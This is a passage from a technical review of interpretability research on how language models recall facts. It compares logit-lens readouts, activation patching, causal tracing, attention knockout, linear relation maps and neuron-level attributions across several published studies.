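| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 to 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The definition always returns a layer, even for a model whose ranks improve smoothly, so finding one in every model is little evidence that the answer forms abruptly. The size of the improvement at that layer is better evidence. Qwen's rank moves nearly all the way to its final value, which is 1 by definition, in one layer, while the other three models' ranks move between half and two-thirds of the way. The accuracies are a weaker guide to abruptness because the paper describes them in one place as averages over all the layers before and after, and in another as values at two adjacent layers.

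The hard decision layer was the same for all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, and for three of the four in Llama and Granite. Changing the number of options didn't move it, and fine-tuning moved it in only one case. Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that a layer that stored facts would vary with the subject matter, so this one more likely has a role specific to multiple choice.

The option labels also affect how much accuracy improves in the last layers. When Qwen answered science questions with options labelled A to D, accuracy rose from 70% after the hard decision layer to 72% at the final layer. With Roman numerals, it rose from 57% to 77%. Both versions tested the same facts, so the larger gain must have come from the labels.

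Other studies separate the choice of an option from the choice of its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to identify the winning option from the model's vectors, then reassigned the letters without moving the options' text. Just after the list of options, the classifiers could find the position of the winning text but not its new letter, and near the end of the prompt this was reversed. Changing the early signal had almost no effect on the output, so the model may not use it in the form that the classifiers detected. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers and found that later layers then raised that letter's probability.

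In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer kept its text but went from, say, D to B. They then patched the last token's vector from the original run into the swapped run, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patch had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large one from there on. Because the correct fact is the same in both runs, this jump shows when the last token's vector comes to carry the answer's letter. If "Italy" were option B in a question about the Colosseum, the layer at which "B" became the most likely answer would not show when the model had linked the Colosseum to Italy.

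### Late answers and missing answers

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, places the event much later than Rana does. Gao argues that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly in the final layers, and reports that between 26.8% and 93.4% of correct answers, depending on the model, never enter the top ten candidates at any intermediate layer. Gao's measure is the emergence point, which is the first layer at which the logit lens ranks the answer $a$ among the top $k$ tokens, with $k$ set to 10:

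$$L_{FEP} = \min\{\,l : \text{rank}_l(a) \le k\,\}$$

If the answer never enters the top ten at an intermediate layer, Gao sets the emergence point to the final layer. An answer that climbs from rank 500 to rank 1 in the last layer therefore gets the same value as one that never emerges and is still at rank 500 in the output. Gao's results combine both cases in a single row labelled "final / never".

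Answers that never emerge are probably common in this dataset. Gao used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions test whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and kept every question, including those that the model gets wrong. Gao reports accuracies for three models, which gave the true answer the highest probability among the reference answers for only 19 to 22% of questions.

A control task in the same paper shows that the rule can label answers as late when a model simply can't do the task. Gao measured emergence points for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which Pythia 6.9B and Gemma 7B can't do without examples. Both models scored 100% late. Gao excludes them from the comparison because the figure doesn't reflect information that emerges late, but the same objection applies to every TruthfulQA question that a model can't answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.5% late on the reviews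 and about 85% on the factual questions. This fits Gao's view that facts emerge later than other answers, but the same gap would also appear if Qwen were much better at judging reviews than at answering TruthfulQA.

Gao also follows only the first token of each answer. TruthfulQA's reference answers are mostly sentences, and a model that knows the answer may begin its sentence with a different word. Gao calls the first-token figure a lower bound, since the complete answer could emerge later. But in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the first token of a multi-token answer emerged at a later layer than the rest, so tracking only that token may make answers seem to emerge later than they do.

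Gao checked the lens in several ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.7% of answers were late with a tuned lens and 85.9% with the logit lens, and removing the final rescaling step changed nothing. When $k$ was raised from 10 to 100, 64.7% were still late. These results make a faulty lens less likely, but they don't distinguish late answers from missing ones. The share of late answers fell to 37.3% in a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions. Gao concludes that such training changes when facts emerge, but that version also scores higher on the benchmark, so fewer of its answers may be missing.

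The same problem affects two of Gao's other claims. Gao infers that memorised facts emerge later than answers a model can work out by logic, because the emergence point for every history question was layer 28, the final layer. But a model that never produced the history answers would give the same result. Gao also switched off attention heads one at a time at the emergence point, found nearly equal effects, and concluded that no single head is responsible. But for most questions the emergence point is the last layer by rule, so the test mostly leaves out the earlier heads that could have brought the answer to the last token.

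Gao could resolve much of this by reporting the answer's rank in the final output and counting only the questions where it ranks first. Until then, the figures of 26.8% to 93.4% are upper limits on the share of answers that emerge at the last layer by this measure, and the true shares may be far lower.

### Comparing right and wrong continuations

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes a gradual change followed by a late preference. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one right and one wrong single-token answer. The model processed each question alone, with the right answer appended, and with the wrong answer appended. Marín measured how each answer moved the vector from its value for the question alone.

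In each of the six usable models, the average lengths of the two displacements differed by at most 5.5%. Their directions diverged over roughly the first half of the network, as the cosine between them fell from 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.80. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, also found that direction matters more than length. In late layers, the angles between vectors reflected how similar the models' predictions were, while the lengths carried contextual information that didn't determine the prediction.

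Marín used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the right token, $t^+$, and the wrong one, $t^-$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p(t^+)}{p(t^+) + p(t^-)}$$

With the right answer appended, $\kappa$ ended between 0.72 and 0.93. With the wrong one appended, it fell to 0.08 in three models, at 85% of depth or later, which makes the wrong token about 11.5 times as probable as the right one. Despite the paper's title, Marín acknowledges that the model may be conforming to the wrong answer rather than rejecting it. The figures fit conformity at least as well as rejection. Marín took the readout at the appended token, and in both runs it favoured the appended answer. Marín proposes appending an unrelated token as a control, which would help separate the two explanations.

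Marín also used activation patching to look for a single layer responsible for the difference, replacing one layer's input in the wrong-answer run with the same layer's input from the right-answer run. In LLaMA-2 13B, this restored almost none of the logit the right token had lost, on average, at any depth. In Mistral 7B, it had a small, very variable effect on some questions. Marín considers these results inconsistent with the simplest account, in which one layer recalls the fact, but accepts that the method may have missed a local mechanism.

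The design makes this null result hard to use. The two runs share every token except the last, so replacing the whole vector at that token, at any layer, should turn one run into the other and recover the logit completely. Replacing vectors at earlier tokens should do nothing, because they are identical in both runs. Neither outcome would help determine whether one layer recalls the fact. In a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was roughly complete at every layer. Marín excluded this result as a coding artefact, partly on the grounds that a patch at the first layer shouldn't be able to restore the answer. A first-layer patch should restore it in this design, although recovery of 138% on some questions suggests that something else was wrong.

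### Why the measured layers differ

Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related models of the same depth. Across the two, the layer at which the answer "appears" ranges from 15 to 29:

| Source | Model | Event | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | Llama 3.1 8B | Readability jumps | 15 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Patching the last token starts to restore the letter | 17 |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama 3.1 8B | The chosen letter's average rank improves most | 18 (23 on one dataset) |
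| *Relation Before Entity* | Llama 3 8B | Patching the last token transfers another subject's answer in over 40% of cases | 20 |
| *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* | Llama 3 8B | A one-token answer ranks first in the tuned lens | about 20 |
| Gao | Llama 3.1 8B | The answer's first token enters the logit lens's top ten | 29 on average, with "never" counted as 32 |

Some of these gaps come from differences in method. The centroid test compares countries only with one another, so a vector can be closest to the "Italy" centroid while the lens still ranks several common words above "Italy". Small gaps mean little, because the studies used different prompts and may number their layers differently. For example, the gap between layers 15 and 17 is too small to show that Llama computes an answer before it computes the letter.

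Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten answers each appear abruptly, one at each layer from 11 to 20. The average then rises by ten percentage points per layer, although no single answer forms gradually. Averaging is less likely to make gradual changes look sudden, because an average jumps only if many answers change together. Rana's jump is therefore good evidence that many answers change at the same layer, while smooth lens averages are only weak evidence against sudden changes in individual answers.

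Measurements on individual prompts are rarer. Lioubashevski and colleagues report saturation layers for individual predictions, but these don't show how quickly the top token took the lead. *RIFT* (2026) estimates the best route by which one token influences another through the network. In 94 to 100% of 576 prompts that contained the answer, the route went from the answer to the end of the prompt in a single jump. On artificial tasks, 87% of the jumps in Qwen3 models happened at one layer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this was layer 25 of 36, the same number as its hard decision layer. The depth varied more on natural text, so an average would look smoother than the individual prompts. But these models were copying an answer from the prompt, not recalling a fact from their weights, and nobody has yet confirmed the layer by intervention.

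Timing also depends on the position in the prompt. *Relation Before Entity* compared pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". In early and middle layers, swapping the vector at the country's name changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while swapping the vector at the last token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, the figures were 2 to 4% at the name and 88 to 97% at the last token. The paper attributes the late change to "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The evidence for delayed routing is strong, but early swaps can't show that the knowledge was already there. Swapping the vector for "France" in the first layers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so it would change the answer even if the model had not yet connected France to Paris.

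The same experiments show how abruptly information appears at the last token. The paper reports the first layer at which swaps there succeed more often than a given threshold, for thresholds from 20% to 50%. When the swaps test for information about the subject, the success rate rises from the lowest threshold to the highest within two layers in all four models, while for the relation this takes eight to ten layers. In Llama 3 8B, the rise occurs over layers 18 to 20 for the subject and 4 to 14 for the relation. At the end of the Colosseum prompt, the request for a country would therefore build up gradually, and the information that singles out Italy would arrive quickly. Part of the slower rise may come from averaging over different pairs of relations.

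*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the subject's vectors had the larger effect until about layer 24. The larger effect shifted to the masked answer position between about layers 25 and 28.

An answer can appear suddenly at one layer even if it was prepared gradually, because attention can copy in one layer what earlier layers took many to produce. Hochman and colleagues found that a subject has to pass through several layers before a fact about it becomes available. A lens can also miss preparation that happens at the last token. When Chen and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to a question, patching showed that the opinion began to influence Llama's answer at the last token around layer 12, but the logit lens showed no clear preference until after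 layer 16. This experiment tested a stated opinion rather than a stored fact, but it shows that information can help determine an answer several layers before it becomes readable as a token.

The results fit best with a mixed account, in which several layers process the subject, an answer reaches the last token within a few layers, and later layers separate it further from competing answers. Narrowing would then be less gradual than the averages suggest. Italy and a few close alternatives would become readable at about the same time, rather than being what remains of a long list that shrinks at every layer.

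### Measurements that would separate the explanations

To find out whether averages hide sudden changes, researchers could track a continuous score for each question, such as the logit of "Italy" minus the highest logit of any other country, and count the layers it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. If most questions' scores rise within one or two layers but the average score takes ten, the smoothness comes from averaging. If most questions' scores also take ten, the change is gradual. The test should include only questions that the model answers correctly, and researchers should report separately how many correct answers never appear.

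Researchers could also measure preparation at the subject by freezing the vector at "Colosseum" after layer $k$, so that all later layers read an unfinished version. They would repeat this for every $k$ and track correct answers on individual facts, averaged over many wordings. A slow rise as $k$ increases would indicate gradual preparation, while a sharp rise at one value would point to a single decisive layer. Unlike swapping subjects, this test keeps the Colosseum's identity fixed and changes only how much processing its vector has received.

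Rana's early moves also need a follow-up. Researchers could take the direction from one centroid to another at the onset layer, add it at each earlier layer in turn, and track where the vector goes. If it returns to the original answer's centroid at the onset, later layers are overriding the change. If it stays near the new centroid and the model still gives its original answer, something other than the vector's position among the centroids must determine the output.

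## Blocking and swapping signals during recall

Researchers can restore a state in a damaged run to test whether that state is enough to recover the answer. They can also block a connection in a normal run to test whether the model can still produce the answer without it. The two tests can give conflicting results when the model has several routes to the same answer.

### Restoring a fact after noise

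Meng and colleagues call their three-run method causal tracing. They compare a clean run, a corrupted run with noise on the subject's embeddings, and a corrupted run in which they return one internal state to its clean value. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability once state $h$ is clean again, then

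$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o],\qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the right answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring $h$ raises it again. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run.

To separate the contributions of different components, Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention on their own. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time:

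| Restored state | Position | Layer with the largest effect | Percentage points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole vector | Subject's last token | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Subject's last token | 17 (centre of the ten) | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Subject's last token | not stated | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Prompt's last token | 32 (centre of the ten) | 8.0 |

The best evidence that middle-layer MLPs recall the fact comes from a further experiment, in which Meng and colleagues restored the clean vector at one layer of the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Freezing the MLPs should make little difference if the restored vector already contains the information needed to answer "Italy", but it should prevent recovery if the vector only identifies the Colosseum and later MLPs have to supply the rest. With the MLPs frozen,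 restoring the lowest layers no longer recovered the answer, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such contrast. So the MLPs in between seem to turn a vector that identifies the subject into one that later layers can use to answer.

Other results support this account. Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, and the pattern held when the noise also covered the token after the subject. Edits made with ROME, the paper's method for changing MLP weights, also generalised best in roughly the same layers. Exceptions included "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Windows Media Player", where it was "Windows".

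This is good evidence that recall needs the MLPs at the subject, but it doesn't show that they store the fact. Restoring the subject's embeddings would remove the noise and completely recover the answer, even if the embeddings didn't contain the Colosseum's country. The frozen MLPs might likewise supply something else that recall needs, such as the information that the Colosseum is a building, or put the vector into a form that attention can use. The tiny effects of single layers are also evidence against the fact being stored in one place.

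### How the method shapes the result

Noisy embeddings don't correspond to any word, so the model may process them abnormally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping one subject for another, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

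In a separate task, where the model chooses between two names, noise largely stopped one early attention head from behaving normally. Zhang and Nanda consider this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced the sharper peak.

But swapping can't reveal components that treat both subjects alike. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden, which misses components that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so a swap leaves that information intact, while noise removes it. Part of the higher peak under noise may therefore come from MLPs restoring the general type of subject rather than the country. The amount of noise also matters, since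 with slightly less the model can still give the right answer.

Restoring several layers together also makes the location less precise. The window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. If layer 20 alone were responsible, every window centred between layers 15 and 24 would show an effect. A broad peak could therefore come from one important layer or from several.

The weak effects of single layers suggest that several matter, but measuring probability exaggerates the contrast between one layer and ten. Suppose each of ten layers independently adds 0.15 to the answer's logit, which raises the odds by 16%. Starting from a probability of 8.5%, restoring one layer adds 1.2 percentage points. Restoring all ten together adds 21 points, while summing ten single-layer gains gives only 12. Zhang and Nanda found more pronounced peaks when they used windows of layers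 than when they summed single-layer effects. They recommend measuring the difference between two logits, which avoids this distortion.

The results also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 correctly recalled facts in each of 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. However, freezing those attention outputs in their corrupted state made little difference. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the freezing method, and report that setting the outputs to zero confirmed that attention was important.

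A simpler explanation is that early attention assembles the subject's name. Restoring its output would give the last token of the name a clean copy of the earlier tokens, which would repair much of the damage even if attention stored no facts. Meng and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where early attention mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They argue that a network with fewer layers has to gather the name within one or two of them. They also think attention may store more of the facts in these models.

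### Blocking attention to the last token

Geva and colleagues started from the fact that only attention can move information between tokens. If the answer at "of" depends on information from "Colosseum", preventing "of" from attending to "Colosseum" should lower the probability of "Italy". Their method, attention knockout, changes the score $S_{ij}$ that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$:

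$$S_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}} = 0$$

The head's remaining weights then grow so that they still sum to one. Geva and colleagues blocked attention this way in all heads of nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, and repeated the test at every depth. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens before "of" lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

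Some of this effect is unrelated to facts, because blocking the first token of a prompt does substantial damage in these models whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token alone, the largest effect of blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation fell from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks for the subject and the relation still remained.

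Blocking all of the subject's tokens except the last usually left the prediction intact, which supports the view that the last token carries the relevant information. Blocking the relation's tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no significant effect. This may be because relation information arrives over several layers, so other layers can compensate when one is blocked.

The order of arrival is also less clear in some later work. Geva and colleagues counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) marked the relation's tokens more precisely and found that blocking either the subject or the relation did the most damage in layers 10 to 20, in English and in other languages. The relation might still come first within that range, but the two stages overlap more than in the original results. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language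 Models* (Wang, 2024) offers separate support for an early relation signal. Some vectors at the last token affected only the relation and could be transplanted into prompts about other subjects.

Attention knockout can also underestimate what the answer depends on. If information from "Colosseum" has already reached "of" at layer 12, blocking the connection at layer 25 doesn't remove it. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once partly for this reason. Information can also reach "of" indirectly, for example through "country", and blocking the direct connection from "Colosseum" leaves this route open.

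### A broad set of attributes at the subject

To find out what the last token could read from the subject, Geva and colleagues measured how many of the tokens that a vector promotes relate to the subject. For each subject $s$, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and kept those that contained the subject's exact name in the text or title. They split these paragraphs into tokens, then removed duplicates, common words and very short fragments. This left a set $A_s$ of about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. They then applied the logit lens to the subject's vector at layer $l$ and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, $T_l$. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that are in the Wikipedia set:

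$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_l \cap A_s|}{50}$$

If 20 of the top 50 tokens for "Colosseum" appeared in its set, the rate would be 40%. Tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would score about 2%.

At the subject's last token, the rate rose throughout the network to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions in the middle and upper layers. The rate was much lower for the subject's embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in a name gave a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, and even the best single token in each name averaged 19.3%.

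The attributes rate measures association more than factual knowledge. "Tourists" would count as an attribute of the Colosseum if the word appeared in the retrieved paragraphs, and so would a city mentioned only in passing. The rate may also rise partly because the logit lens works better in later layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is most reliable.

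To find where the attributes come from, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs or attention layers to zero at the subject's last token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence that MLPs carry out enrichment. The 88% may overstate how much factual information the MLPs add. Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output in any task, so removing it could disrupt the vector before enrichment begins.

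### Selecting one attribute

Geva and colleagues next looked for when the answer reaches the last token. They converted the output of each attention layer at that token into token scores and checked whether the top-scoring token matched the model's final answer. At least one such match, which they call an extraction event, occurred for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. MLP outputs at the last token produced a match for only 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, so the answer arrives more often through attention than through MLPs.

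GPT-2 XL had an attention match on 68.2% of prompts, but on only 30.2% when the last token was prevented from attending to the subject. Replacing the subject's vectors with ones from early layers also reduced extraction, by up to half. Replacing the other tokens' vectors in the same way had a weaker effect. Extraction therefore seems to depend on enrichment. But in 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events, the weights of some head also linked a token in the subject's name directly to the answer.

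When attention ranked the answer first at the last token, the answer's average rank at the subject was 999.5. In the Colosseum example, hundreds of tokens might rank above "Italy" at "Colosseum" even when attention ranks "Italy" first at "of". The model doesn't seem to remove these other tokens one by one at the subject, where the attributes rate continues to rise. Narrowing here means that the relation selects one attribute from the broad set at the subject, and the selection appears at the last token.

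The figure of 999.5 is an average, so a few answers ranked very far down could account for much of it. It also depends on the logit lens, which may miss attributes that attention can extract easily. Results from other methods suggest that the right attribute is often easier to recover from the subject's vector than this rank implies.

### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map could reproduce this selection for every subject of a given relation. Let $F_r(s)$ be the final vector that the model computes for relation $r$ when the subject's vector at some middle layer is $s$. They approximated it as

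$$F_r(s) \approx \beta W_r s + b_r,\qquad W_r = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F_r}{\partial s}\right],\qquad b_r = \mathbb{E}\left[F_r(s) - \frac{\partial F_r}{\partial s}s\right]$$

The derivative shows how the final vector responds to a small change in the subject's vector, $s$. Averaging it over eight examples gives $W_r$, which is multiplied by a constant $\beta$ because the average underestimates the size of the response. For "is in the country of", $b_r$ would supply much of what the answers have in common, and $\beta W_r s$ would shift the result towards Italy when $s$ is the vector for the Colosseum.

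They applied the maps to new subjects in GPT-J and measured faithfulness, the share of cases in which a map's top token matched the model's own. Across 47 relations, including the countries of landmarks, faithfulness averaged 59% and exceeded 60% for almost half of them. Applying the same method to the subject's embedding worked much worse, which again suggests that enrichment matters.

| Relation | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
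|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 84–87%, depending on the wording |
| Sport that a person plays | 78–81% |
| A person's occupation | 41–46% |
| Chief executive of a company | below 6% |

Hernandez and colleagues also used the inverse of $W_r$ to calculate how to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer. This succeeded in 81% of cases on average, so the directions that the maps identify affect the output.

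Another experiment misled GPT-J with prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model gave the right answer only 2% of the time. Applying the linear map to the last mention of the subject ranked the right answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The true attribute often remains available at the subject even when the model outputs something else, as one would expect if recall selects attributes without erasing the others.

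The maps fail most often when the answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried reached 6% faithfulness. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode the answer linearly at one layer, and that it may use a more complicated process over several layers.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar range in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. They tested whether they could predict this variation from the subject's vector before the prompt specified a relation. Using the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", they estimated which tokens each subject's vector would promote and recorded the rank of the model's eventual answer. Across 28 relations, better ranks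 correlated with higher faithfulness (0.74). For landmarks, the right country was among the top five tokens in 30% of cases, even though the prompt didn't mention countries. A linear map therefore seems to work best when enrichment has already made the answer prominent.

A map can also do well on a relation with only a few possible answers, even when the subject doesn't strongly suggest any of them. High faithfulness can even be trivial, because the studies score only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where people had studied, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

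A linear map summarises everything that happens between the subject's vector and the answer. Many heads and MLPs that each respond linearly would also add up to a single linear map, so success with these maps is compatible with distributed injection and doesn't show that one component performs the selection.

### Recall at the relation's tokens

In the examples so far, the subject supplies a set of attributes and the last token selects one. But when the relation follows the subject, the model can begin to combine the two before the last token. In the Colosseum prompt, "country" comes after "Colosseum", so the vector at "country" may already favour Italy before the model reaches "of".

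In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied 889 prompts of the form "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B. They scored small parts of each layer by how much they raised the log probability of the answer, and traced which earlier MLP parts activated the important attention parts. In the first two of the four stages they describe, MLPs enrich the subject at its own position and attention there extracts its features. In the last two, later layers repeat both steps at the relation's tokens and the last token, using the subject's features together with the relation. Both MLPs and attention contribute to the final extraction.

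To check this account, they compared the logit of the right answer with that of a conflicting one. For Mozart's mother, for example, they compared "Maria" with "Leopold", his father's name. The difference was small in every layer at "Mozart", but rose sharply from layers 19 to 20 at the relation and last tokens. The small difference at "Mozart" is weak evidence, because the vector there is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father". Any preference for Maria would help with one question and hurt with the other, so the average could be near zero even if the vector strongly favoured one parent. The sharp rise at the later tokens is more informative, because it shows where the model starts to use the relation to choose between the two names.

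Errors on longer questions are further evidence that the relation's tokens can hold an answer. To complete "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model has to get from Mozart to Maria and then to Leopold. On 568 such questions about people, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the intermediate person, here Maria, 42.4%. Activation patching showed that the first relation word, "mother", had a larger influence when the model made this mistake. Yu and colleagues argue that "Maria" is already present at "mother" and that later layers copy it to the end of the prompt, where it outweighs "Leopold".

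On simple questions, the relation's tokens appeared less important under patching than under the scoring method, so how much they usually contribute is uncertain. Other results also suggest they play a role. Chughtai and colleagues found that some information about the subject had moved to the relation's tokens before the last token attended to them. When Geva and colleagues let the prompt's last token attend only to itself and the subject's last token, the share of prompts with an extraction event fell from 68.2% to 44.4%. The blocked tokens could have supplied the relation, part of the answer or both.

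*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* examined where the last token gets its information about the relation. The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a prompt involved, using the vectors that attention heads add just before the model answers. With five examples per relation, the classifiers reached 91% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers kept only what the heads had read from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the information that distinguishes the relations therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

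The classifiers had to choose among 16 relations, and their performance varied widely. On a measure that combines precision and recall, they scored 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to, but only 40% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations with many possible answers, much as the linear maps did poorly on parents and chief executives. It was also lower when a classifier drew on more heads. This could mean that the model spreads some relations across more heads than others, but the model may not depend on the same heads as the classifier. The researchers would have to intervene on those heads to find out.

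## Adding up what heads and neurons contribute

Patching and blocking show which positions and depths matter, but usually for whole vectors or several layers at once. Each logit is a sum of contributions, so researchers can find out what a single head or neuron does by listing these contributions and seeing which were large.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Let $o_c$ be the vector that component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the last token. A component here can be a head, an MLP, a single neuron or the original embedding. Before unembedding, the model rescales the final vector, mainly by dividing it by its size, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ stays fixed at its value from the run, the logit of token $v$ is a plain sum:

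$$\text{logit}(v) = \sum_c \frac{o_c\cdot w_v}{\sigma}$$

Here $w_v$ is the column of the output matrix $W^{out}$ for $v$. Each term is one component's direct logit attribution, which amounts to applying the logit lens to that component's output instead of to the whole vector. Researchers usually subtract each component's average contribution over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the output probabilities.

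A head's term splits further into one part for each token the head attends to. Chughtai and colleagues used this split to distinguish the part due to "Colosseum" from the part due to "country".

The method measures only direct effects, so it gives all the credit to the heads that carry the information to "of" and none to the MLPs that enrich the subject at "Colosseum", even if the answer depends on those MLPs. Some terms may also cancel. If one layer writes "Rome" and a later layer erases it, the first gets a positive score and the second a negative one, although together they change nothing.

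### MLPs as key-value memories

An MLP's contribution splits into one term per neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it, leaving out constant terms, as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The key $k_i$ contains neuron $i$'s input weights and the value $v_i$ its output weights. The function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. The better the input $x$ matches the key, the larger the multiple of the value that the neuron adds to the stream. Multiplying a value by the output matrix gives one score per token, and the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores. For example, a neuron whose key matches requests for a country and whose value points towards country names would raise the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and "Albania" together.

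To find out what real keys respond to, the researchers took 160 random neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 training fragments that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns among the fragments and found at least one for every neuron. In lower layers, the fragments often ended in the same word, while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

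The values were harder to interpret. In the first ten layers, a value's top token almost never matched the word that came next in the neuron's strongest example. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%. This is thousands of times the chance rate, but most values still had no obvious link to their keys.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The average neuron must therefore be active on a similar share of inputs, so the 25 inputs that activate it most strongly show only a small part of what it does. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token wasn't the top token of any single neuron, so even within one MLP, the top token usually comes from the combined output of many neurons. These figures are for ordinary next-word prediction, and the study didn't test facts separately.

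Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treated each MLP's output as an update to a running distribution over tokens. They found that single values often promote a recognisable concept, and used this to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds the values nearly as interpretable as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a large set of mostly inactive features.

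Calling these neurons memories is partly a matter of interpretation. Beckmann points out that any matrix multiplication can be described either as detecting patterns in its input or as retrieving stored vectors, and that the arithmetic is identical. Beckmann suggests a way to tell the two apart, by measuring how much of the total weight leading into an output feature comes from its largest single input:

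$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

A value near 1 would suggest retrieval, because one input, such as a feature for the Colosseum, contributes most of the output, while a value near 0 would suggest that many inputs combine to produce it. Beckmann proposes this as a test for future work and reports no measurements.

### Four groups of components

Chughtai and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers. They kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first.

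They sorted attention heads by where their contribution to the right answer came from. In a subject head, the contribution from the subject's tokens is on average more than ten times the contribution from the relation's tokens. In a relation head, the ratio is reversed. Mixed heads fall in between. The MLPs at the last token form a fourth group.

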